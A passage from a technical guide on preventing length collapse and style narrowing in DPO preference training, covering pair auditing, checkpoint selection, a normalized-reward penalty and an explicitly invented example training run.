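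2. Before training, generate answers from the starting model on held-out prompts and write down an acceptable range for the median length. The starting model's median is a useful guide, but the range should depend on what readers need, since the starting model may already pad its answers. Set a limit on the share of answers that reach the length cap, and choose a variety measure with a minimum value. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to excuse a short median later because the win rate looks good.

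3. Train with ordinary DPO at modest settings and save early checkpoints. Choose between settings by testing generated answers, not by validation loss. Mahadik and colleagues found that the combination with the lowest validation loss was on average only about halfway between the worst and the best on their benchmarks. Short runs can narrow the field, since rankings after 30% of training had correlations of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ones. But these were rankings of quality, and a setting that looks good at 30% can still shorten answers later.

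4. Change one thing at a time, according to the symptom. Lambert recommends changing the data before the loss, because data usually matter more than small differences between objectives. If a new loss does seem necessary, tune it and DPO with about the same number of runs.

5. Test the selected model on new prompts, with the sampling settings that users will have. Choosing among many checkpoints makes the winner's score on the original prompts slightly too optimistic.

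### Matching the change to the symptom

The matches in this table have uneven support, and few of the experiments tested length collapse directly.

| Symptom | First change to try | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get shorter, and chosen responses are shorter than rejected ones | Match lengths within pairs, or reverse pairs that differ only in style | Experiments, with incomplete or excessive correction |
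| Answers get longer, and chosen responses are longer | Park's penalty or SamPO | Several experiments, not consistent across datasets |
| Answers get shorter although lengths match | Add pairs in which the preferred style is longer, or a small supervised term | Reasoning for the pairs; one small experiment for the term |
| Chosen responses lose probability and quality falls | Remove pairs with very similar responses, or add a supervised term | Experiments on refusals and reasoning |
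| Text runs on or repeats | Check the end-of-sequence tokens, then lower the learning rate | Reasoning for the check; one experiment for the rate |
| Style narrows at normal length | Select pairs for variety, as in DivPO | Experiments on invented people and story keywords |

When the pairs contain a length gap, another option is to build new ones by revision. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* describes asking a strong model to improve an answer while changing as little as possible. The method uses the revised answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one, and leaves out pairs whose lengths differ too much. Training on these pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a set of hard questions from 41.5% to 49.1%, compared with 46.1% after training on pairs of its own answers ranked by a judge. This supports revision as a source of good pairs,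 but its effect on length collapse is still inferred rather than measured.

A fall in the chosen responses' probability calls for a change only if quality also falls, because displacement can be harmless. One recent alternative to a supervised term comes from Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They average DPO's log-ratios over tokens and add the penalty

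λ · (log((P_c + P_r) / (P_c,ref + P_r,ref)))²

where P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, as in ORPO, and "ref" marks the same quantity under the reference model. Suppose the reference values are 0.45 and 0.37. Moving to 0.55 and 0.27 costs nothing, because the total is still 0.82, while falling to 0.30 and 0.10 costs about 0.5λ. The rejected response can then lose probability without penalty only if the chosen one gains it.

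Im and colleagues found that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of over 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and over 9% on general benchmarks.

The penalty would do little against early stopping. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the stopping probability rises from 0.5% to 2%, the mean log-probabilities of the two responses fall by about 0.01. With β = 5, λ would have to be about 100 for the penalty to cancel the resulting drop in the averaged DPO loss. Changing the preference pairs is a better first step to fix short answers.

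If the trained model produces run-on text, the first thing to check is whether the responses in the training data still end with an end-of-sequence token after truncation. If they do, the learning rate may be too high. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment, a lower rate prevented the very long answers, but the average answer was shorter than before training.

There is no obvious reason for a length correction to help when responses are a normal length but narrow in style. An earlier checkpoint or a higher β should preserve more of the starting model's variety, but this is based more on the theory of DPO than on direct tests. A supervised term could narrow the style further if all the chosen responses came from one model.

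### An invented run

The figures in this example are invented. A developer wants a model to write explanations of moderate length. On 200 held-out prompts, the starting model's median response length is 240 tokens, and the developer accepts anything from 180 to 300. Semantic variety D, measured on 16 answers per prompt, must stay above 0.24. In the audit, the chosen response is shorter in 66% of the 10,000 pairs. The developer trains for one epoch with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

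| Checkpoint | Median tokens | Variety D | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | 0.30 | – |
| 10% | 225 | 0.29 | 56% |
| 25% | 190 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 50% | 120 | 0.21 | 64% |
| 100% | 60 | 0.12 | 58% |

The checkpoint at 25% is the one to keep because it has the higher win rate of the two that meet both limits. The checkpoint at 50% has an even higher win rate, but its answers are half as long as the starting model's and it also fails the variety test. The judge may also be biased towards short answers, so the win rates are worth recalculating on comparisons where the two answers have similar lengths.

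This choice is provisional. If response lengths have a standard deviation of about 100 tokens, the standard error of a median over 200 prompts is about 9 tokens, so a true median below 180 is quite possible. The developer should test the checkpoint on several hundred new prompts and look at each type of prompt separately. If the median on the new prompts is below 180, the checkpoint at 10% is the safer choice.

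Length was still falling quickly at 25%, so stopping there limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause. The audit found a clear length gap, so the next run should change the pairs and keep β and the learning rate the same. Suppose the developer removes pairs whose responses differ in length by more than 10%, and 6,000 remain. An epoch on 6,000 pairs has fewer steps, which could itself keep answers longer, so the developer also trains on a random 6,000 of the original pairs for the same number of steps.

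If the random pairs still produce a median of about 90 tokens and the matched pairs produce 210, the length gap was probably the main cause, and the developer can choose the best checkpoint from the matched run. If both medians are about 90, the preferred style may simply be brief. The developer could then try an averaged supervised term with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, if the chosen responses are long enough. If both medians are above 180, the smaller number of updates probably made the difference, and a lower learning rate on the full dataset is worth testing.
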